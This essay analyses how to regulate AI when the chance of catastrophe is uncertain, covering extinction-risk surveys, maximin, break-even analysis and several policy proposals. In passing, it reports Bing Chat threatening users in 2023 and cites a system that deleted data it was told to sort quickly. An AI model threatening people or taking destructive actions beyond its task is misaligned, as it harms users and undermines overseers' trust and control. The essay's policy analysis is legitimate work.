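Frazier gives a vivid example in *Why Academic Debates About AI Mislead Lawmakers*, where he imagines a senator gravely asking, as cameras flash, whether AI might "wake up" and take over the world. The Competitive Enterprise Institute similarly complains in *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates* that speculative existential threats dominate discussion online. Some AI dangers are easy to picture, which may explain why people would exaggerate them but is not evidence that they have. Sunstein and Zeckhauser recognized that a disaster without precedent can also get too little attention. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper,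 Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986.

The premise about probability matters most, and the available estimates for human extinction do not support it in the sense the 2011 article's argument requires. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median probability they gave for "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. When the question was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, the median was 10%. The second probability should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI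 advances could cause that outcome, so the estimates are evidently rough. The questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive.

Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction separately in a 2022 forecasting tournament, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median estimate that AI would cause this by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions. Even the lower figure is 3,800 times one in a million, and in a world of eight billion people it implies about 30 million expected deaths. Worrying about a risk of that size is not probability neglect, although the estimate could be far too high. Both studies also predate the models of 2026. Other writers reject such numbers altogether, and Lawfare has published a defense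 of AI regulation that uses maximin instead.

Some harms from AI have already happened. Dickinson discusses a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while Uber was testing it, and Frazier himself mentions the tragedies among young users. These cases don't make extinction likely, but a legislator who wants rules on self-driving cars or on chatbots for children is responding to harm that has occurred. The charge of probability neglect is stronger against a rule justified only by the risk of extinction.

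### Who gains, and who pays?

Dickinson's point about officials' incentives is plausible, since a legislator can win votes by responding to a scare. But others gain from delay. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries put off regulation by insisting that the science was not settled. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." Casper and colleagues see the same argument in recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy.

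One of their examples is Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argued in Fortune (2024) that the United States should regulate only AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Another is an article by seventeen researchers who asked for strong evidence before any policy that is hard to reverse. Five of them had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and the article did not disclose those ties.

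Casado could be right despite his interest in the outcome, just as a bill could be right despite a senator's wish for publicity. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the people calling for evidence are a varied group. Dickinson adds that large companies often prefer to shape a law rather than stop it. When California passed its consumer privacy act in 2018, lobbyists helped soften it, and big firms could afford compliance more easily than small ones. Incentives push in several directions, so they can't show whether a given rule is excessive.

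In the more useful part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, often by requiring documents. Ignorance may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little incentive to publish it. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures to produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

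Two state laws require some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

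Critics are right that such duties cost money. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible but do not measure it, and Frazier reports that the European Union's data protection law cost Fortune 500 companies around $16 million each and medium-sized businesses $3 million. But even $16 million would be about 3% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the New York law covers, and the law does not apply to the small firms Frazier worries about most.

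A law limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow would be a substantive rule, and it could do enormous harm. Frazier asks lawmakers to count "lives unsaved" against regulation. That demand is serious here, because if the limit delayed a useful drug by two years, some patients would die waiting. Supporters would have to weigh those deaths against the catastrophe they hope to prevent, so they would need some idea of how likely it is and how much the limit would reduce the risk. A rule that only requires a company to report a serious incident within 72 hours can be worth having on much less evidence.

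## Precaution when the probability is unknown, 2020 to 2026

To fairly accuse frightened people of neglecting a probability, a critic needs some idea of what that probability is. Sunstein ran into this problem in early 2020, in two columns about the coronavirus written a few weeks apart.

In the first, for Bloomberg Opinion, Sunstein wrote that no one could yet specify the size of the threat, but that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be." He blamed probability neglect, described the electric shock experiment, and advised officials to calm people by telling them the odds. UnHerd asked how he could know that people were exaggerating the threat if no one knew how big it was.

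Sunstein could partly answer that most Americans probably did have a very low chance of catching the virus that week, and that the unknown was how far it would spread. But he also predicted that, unless the authorities contained the disease soon, it would cause much more fear and disruption than the actual risk warranted, and this prediction depended on the number he said nobody had.

By March 26, 2020, Sunstein was recommending expensive precautions. In his Bloomberg Opinion column *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, Sunstein (2020) still relied on cost-benefit analysis, but now he had estimates to work with. Two researchers at the University of Chicago had calculated that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million deaths in seven months. At about $10 million per life, that came to $17 trillion, or a little over $8 trillion after adjusting for the victims' ages.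 Economists at the University of Wyoming put the net benefit of stricter distancing at about $5 trillion, though they warned that a very slow economic recovery could eliminate it. Sunstein also wrote that President Trump was reckless to suggest a return to normal by Easter.

Sunstein applied the same method as before, but he changed his advice because economists had now produced estimates. The virus kept spreading while they worked, and if the danger had moved faster, their estimates might have come too late.

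### Risk and uncertainty

Sunstein (2024) takes up the general problem in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. People know the possible outcomes in both cases, but they can assign a probability to each outcome only under risk. Sunstein sets aside a worse condition, ignorance, in which people don't even know the possible outcomes.

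Many real cases fall between risk and pure uncertainty. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" when people know only that a probability lies within some range. A range of 1.99% to 2% is almost as good as a known risk, while a range of 1% to 99% gives almost no information.

John Maynard Keynes, who made a similar distinction in the same year as Knight, later described how people hide their uncertainty from themselves, for example by assuming that the future will resemble the past. Sunstein's example is someone who reasons that AI won't do horrific harm because earlier technologies didn't. He doubts that this reasoning can be trusted when the situation is new. His doubt is a problem for Dickinson, whose case against AI laws relies heavily on past scares about elevators and comic books.

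Many economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein agrees that choices reveal something, but he notes that his two Labrador retrievers also make choices about cars and strange noises, which doesn't mean they never face uncertainty. He asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who derive probabilities from observed frequencies can't answer, and he doubts that Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, have any better basis for an answer.

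A Bayesian could reply that a regulator has to decide anyway, and that the decision will imply some odds even if the regulator refuses to name them. Sunstein accepts this, but he agrees with Jon Elster that being able to get a number out of someone is no reason to act on it.

### When the worst case should decide

A regulator who does not know the probabilities may be drawn to maximin, the worst-case rule that some of the Basel students used to choose between medicines. The regulator would not be repeating the students' mistake, which was to ignore the exact probabilities they had been given.

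The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example. Option A either gives you $100 or gets you shot, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, A might be the better choice. If you have no idea how likely it is, B looks wiser, since you give up only $50 to be sure of not being shot.

Gardiner takes his conditions from John Rawls, who thought that maximin made sense only in special circumstances:

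1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The person choosing cares very little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Without this requirement, anyone could justify any precaution by inventing a disaster. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic already means judging its probability to be very low. So even maximin requires a rough initial judgment about probability.

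Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops met these conditions, and Elster had argued in 1983 for applying maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein says the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. Elster's worst-case reasoning about nuclear power points toward the same reaction that Sunstein and Zeckhauser condemned after Three Mile Island.

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. The first is that the argument for it is trivial, since no one needs a theory to justify spending a dollar to avert a catastrophe. Real precautions require large sacrifices, so Rawls's second condition usually fails. Trying to eliminate the worst case in every pandemic, for example, might keep people at home indefinitely.

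Economists also objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would choose a life that was certain to be very bad over a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one. Sunstein answers that this example specifies the probabilities, which maximin's defenders assume nobody knows. But he grants that the objection could hold under bounded uncertainty, for instance if people know that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%.

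The third objection is Friedman's. The last, which Sunstein considers the strongest, is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say something about the probability of a catastrophe, such as that it is between 1% and 5%. Sunstein accepts this but insists that exotic cases do arise, and that "we are living with some of them."

Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much would be lost by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown odds. Maximin would lead to a ban, which would be foolish if society could easily absorb the loss. A ban would look much better if the possible loss were millions of deaths and the possible gain were small. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily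 to eliminate even one of them, it might have nothing left for an extremely bad outcome that was 90% likely.

This leads him to a two-sided view of AI. He says that removing every worst case would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." But he thinks strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. Although he spent much of his career warning against excessive precaution, he ends, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it."

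The two halves are compatible as long as the strong measures preserve most of the gains, but Sunstein doesn't say which measures would do that or how to tell when waiting is imprudent. Precautions can also have catastrophic worst cases, since a society that restricts AI might lack the system that would have stopped a pandemic. If the worst outcome is about equally terrible whatever the government does, maximin provides no basis for choosing between policies.

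### Unknown is not the same as low

Some opponents of AI restrictions draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They write that a forecaster can support a probability in three ways, none of which works for this risk.

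Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Extinction by AI has no similar precedent and no comparable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgment and differ widely. In the forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates at least a hundred times lower.

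A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

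This is a strong argument against treating a figure like 3% as a measurement. But objecting to regulation because the probability is unknown is different from objecting because it is low. Critics who call the probability low are making an estimate and have to defend it. If they do that well, they can accuse their opponents of overreacting, as Sunstein and Zeckhauser do. Critics who call it unknown can ask for better evidence, but they can't also say that worried people are neglecting how unlikely the danger is.

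The two objections also imply different responses. The government should spend its money on something else if the risk is low, but finding out more may be quite valuable if the risk is unknown.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly make the second objection, but they lean toward the first when they argue that forecasters probably guess too high. People who fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, for instance, and under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who calls something impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under the essay that it is hard to be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

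They still want governments to act. They favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they leave the details to later essays. The same reader asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. That is a fair request, because a policy chosen only for its value when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when the risk is high.

Tokson (2024) replied to them directly in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that governments have long acted on dangers they couldn't quantify, including pandemics and climate change. He says uncertainty is a reason to use maximin when a technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, and that waiting for precise numbers could mean acting too late. He calls California's proposed SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for developers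 of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction.

Tokson also thinks the risk can be estimated by breaking it into three parts. One could estimate the chance that AI will surpass humans from its progress in chess, aerial combat and standardized tests. One could estimate the chance that such an AI would pursue the wrong goals from existing failures, such as a system that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it. The chance that it would then wipe people out could be estimated from the species that humans and invasive animals have driven extinct. Multiplying the three gives a probability of human extinction.

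The parts are easier to think about than the whole, but multiplying them multiplies their errors. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. If the combined estimate is good enough to use, the case for maximin weakens, because Rawls's first condition no longer holds.

Tokson sensibly concedes that regulation might still be wrong if the AI benefits it prevented would outweigh the harms. Strict maximin would ignore those benefits unless they affected the worst case. His view is therefore closer to Sunstein's than to maximin, and he is right that uncertainty alone doesn't rule out regulation.

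### How much a rule has to achieve

Break-even analysis lets a regulator make some decisions without knowing the probability. The regulator works out how large a rule's benefit, or its reduction in risk, would have to be to justify the cost. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which figure in that range is likely, but the rule is worth having because even the lowest exceeds the cost. Similarly, if a use of AI costs society $500 million and has benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

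These cases are easy because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein admits that the method fails when the costs and benefits could each range from zero to $900 billion or more and nobody can assign probabilities. He rejects the old suggestion of treating all the possibilities as equally likely because he considers it arbitrary.

In harder cases the method can at least show what people would have to believe. Consider a hypothetical AI rule that costs $5 billion and is meant to prevent a $10 trillion loss, which is roughly the value that American agencies would place on a million lives. The rule pays for itself if

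reduction in probability × size of the loss ≥ cost of the rule + benefits forgone.

If the rule doesn't reduce the benefits of AI, it has to cut the probability of the loss by 1 in 2,000, which is $5 billion divided by $10 trillion. If it delays or prevents $45 billion of those benefits, its total cost is $50 billion, and the required cut rises to 1 in 200.

The rule's value depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the chance of the loss is 10% and the rule leaves it at 10%, the rule is worth nothing. If the chance is only 0.1% and the rule cuts it to 0.04%, the rule is worth $6 billion, which covers the $5 billion cost but is far too little if the rule also forfeits $45 billion. The size of the risk matters only because a rule can't remove more risk than there is. If the chance of the loss is one in a million, even a perfect rule is worth just $10 million.

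A supporter of a rule who cites a frightening estimate of extinction must also show what the rule would change, which is harder. An opponent who says the risk is low has to say how low. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that policy requires an estimate of what an intervention would cause, which a probability of doom alone doesn't provide.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population of under nine billion, that would save about 181,500 American lives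 on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

The calculation doesn't count foreigners or give any special weight to future generations, and most of its assumptions are cautious. Its weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They may well be right, but this is a judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably give it no more authority than any other.

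Break-even analysis makes the judgment easier to assess. On Shulman and Thornley's other figures, the package would break even if it cut the risk by only about 1 in 1,600. The AI part is funding for research on safety and governance, which they think might cost up to $10 billion. On the same figures, it would break even at about 1 in 65,000. Someone who is very unsure about AI could still think the research would reduce the risk by that much.

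The case for funding research doesn't extend to restrictions on AI, which can take a useful product away from people. Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures for diseases. They use the method that Sunstein and Zeckhauser recommended for avoiding overreaction, and here it supports spending more to prevent an improbable disaster.

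### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Sunstein's advice depends on whether we would learn anything by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that we may learn more by using AI. In this economic model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but with probability μ the technology also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner is more likely to discover the damage before the second period if adoption is wider in the first.

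Suppose first that society can easily abandon AI. A planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt it only if μ were below b/d. A planner who can learn from use should accept a higher chance of harm, because a bad result in the first period lets society stop before the second. The payoff from full adoption is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight on the second period. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in that denominator, but the payoff requires a plus.) If the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 25% to about 39%.

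The result changes if society can't reverse adoption. A planner who was inclined to adopt AI should adopt it more slowly, to avoid damage that can't be undone, while one who was inclined against it may still want a limited trial. If laboratories can discover the harm without public use, society has no reason to speed up adoption in order to learn, and it may have reason to delay if adoption is irreversible.

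Gans is mainly concerned with harms like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the argument is convincing for many of them. It doesn't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to use the lesson. Gans also assumes that the planner starts with a probability of harm, so the model deals with risk rather than Knightian uncertainty.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, while they learn more and build the ability to regulate it well later. Winter directs LawAI, a research institute where Bullock is a senior research fellow. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can predict how. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start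 too late.

Winter and Bullock propose reports to the government, independent audits, more money for testing models, better pay for government experts, and protection against the theft of AI systems, among other measures. Most of these would cost companies little. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions, which can become outdated. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

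Winter and Bullock accept that even a small chance of an infinite loss could in theory outweigh a large finite benefit. But they doubt that this supports restricting AI in democracies, because authoritarian states would keep developing it and AI might prevent a catastrophe. They prefer to rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Sunstein distrusts this kind of inference from the past, though Winter and Bullock admit that it is only a rough guide.

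They are less careful about public money. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on preparation, and they say that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify a measure a thousand times over. This doesn't follow, because a 5% chance of a tiny improvement could be worth very little. Each proposal should have to pass the same break-even test as any other rule, and the cheap ones, like the reporting rule, would probably pass easily.

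They also consider the objection that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or abuse it. They answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list.

Deciding when to stop preparing and act is harder. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need is clear, while Sunstein defends strong measures when waiting for clarity is itself dangerous. One of Winter and Bullock's suggestions would narrow this gap. A legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. This would avoid the months it takes to pass a new law, but it would work only if legislators could name the right warning sign in advance and testers could detect it in time.
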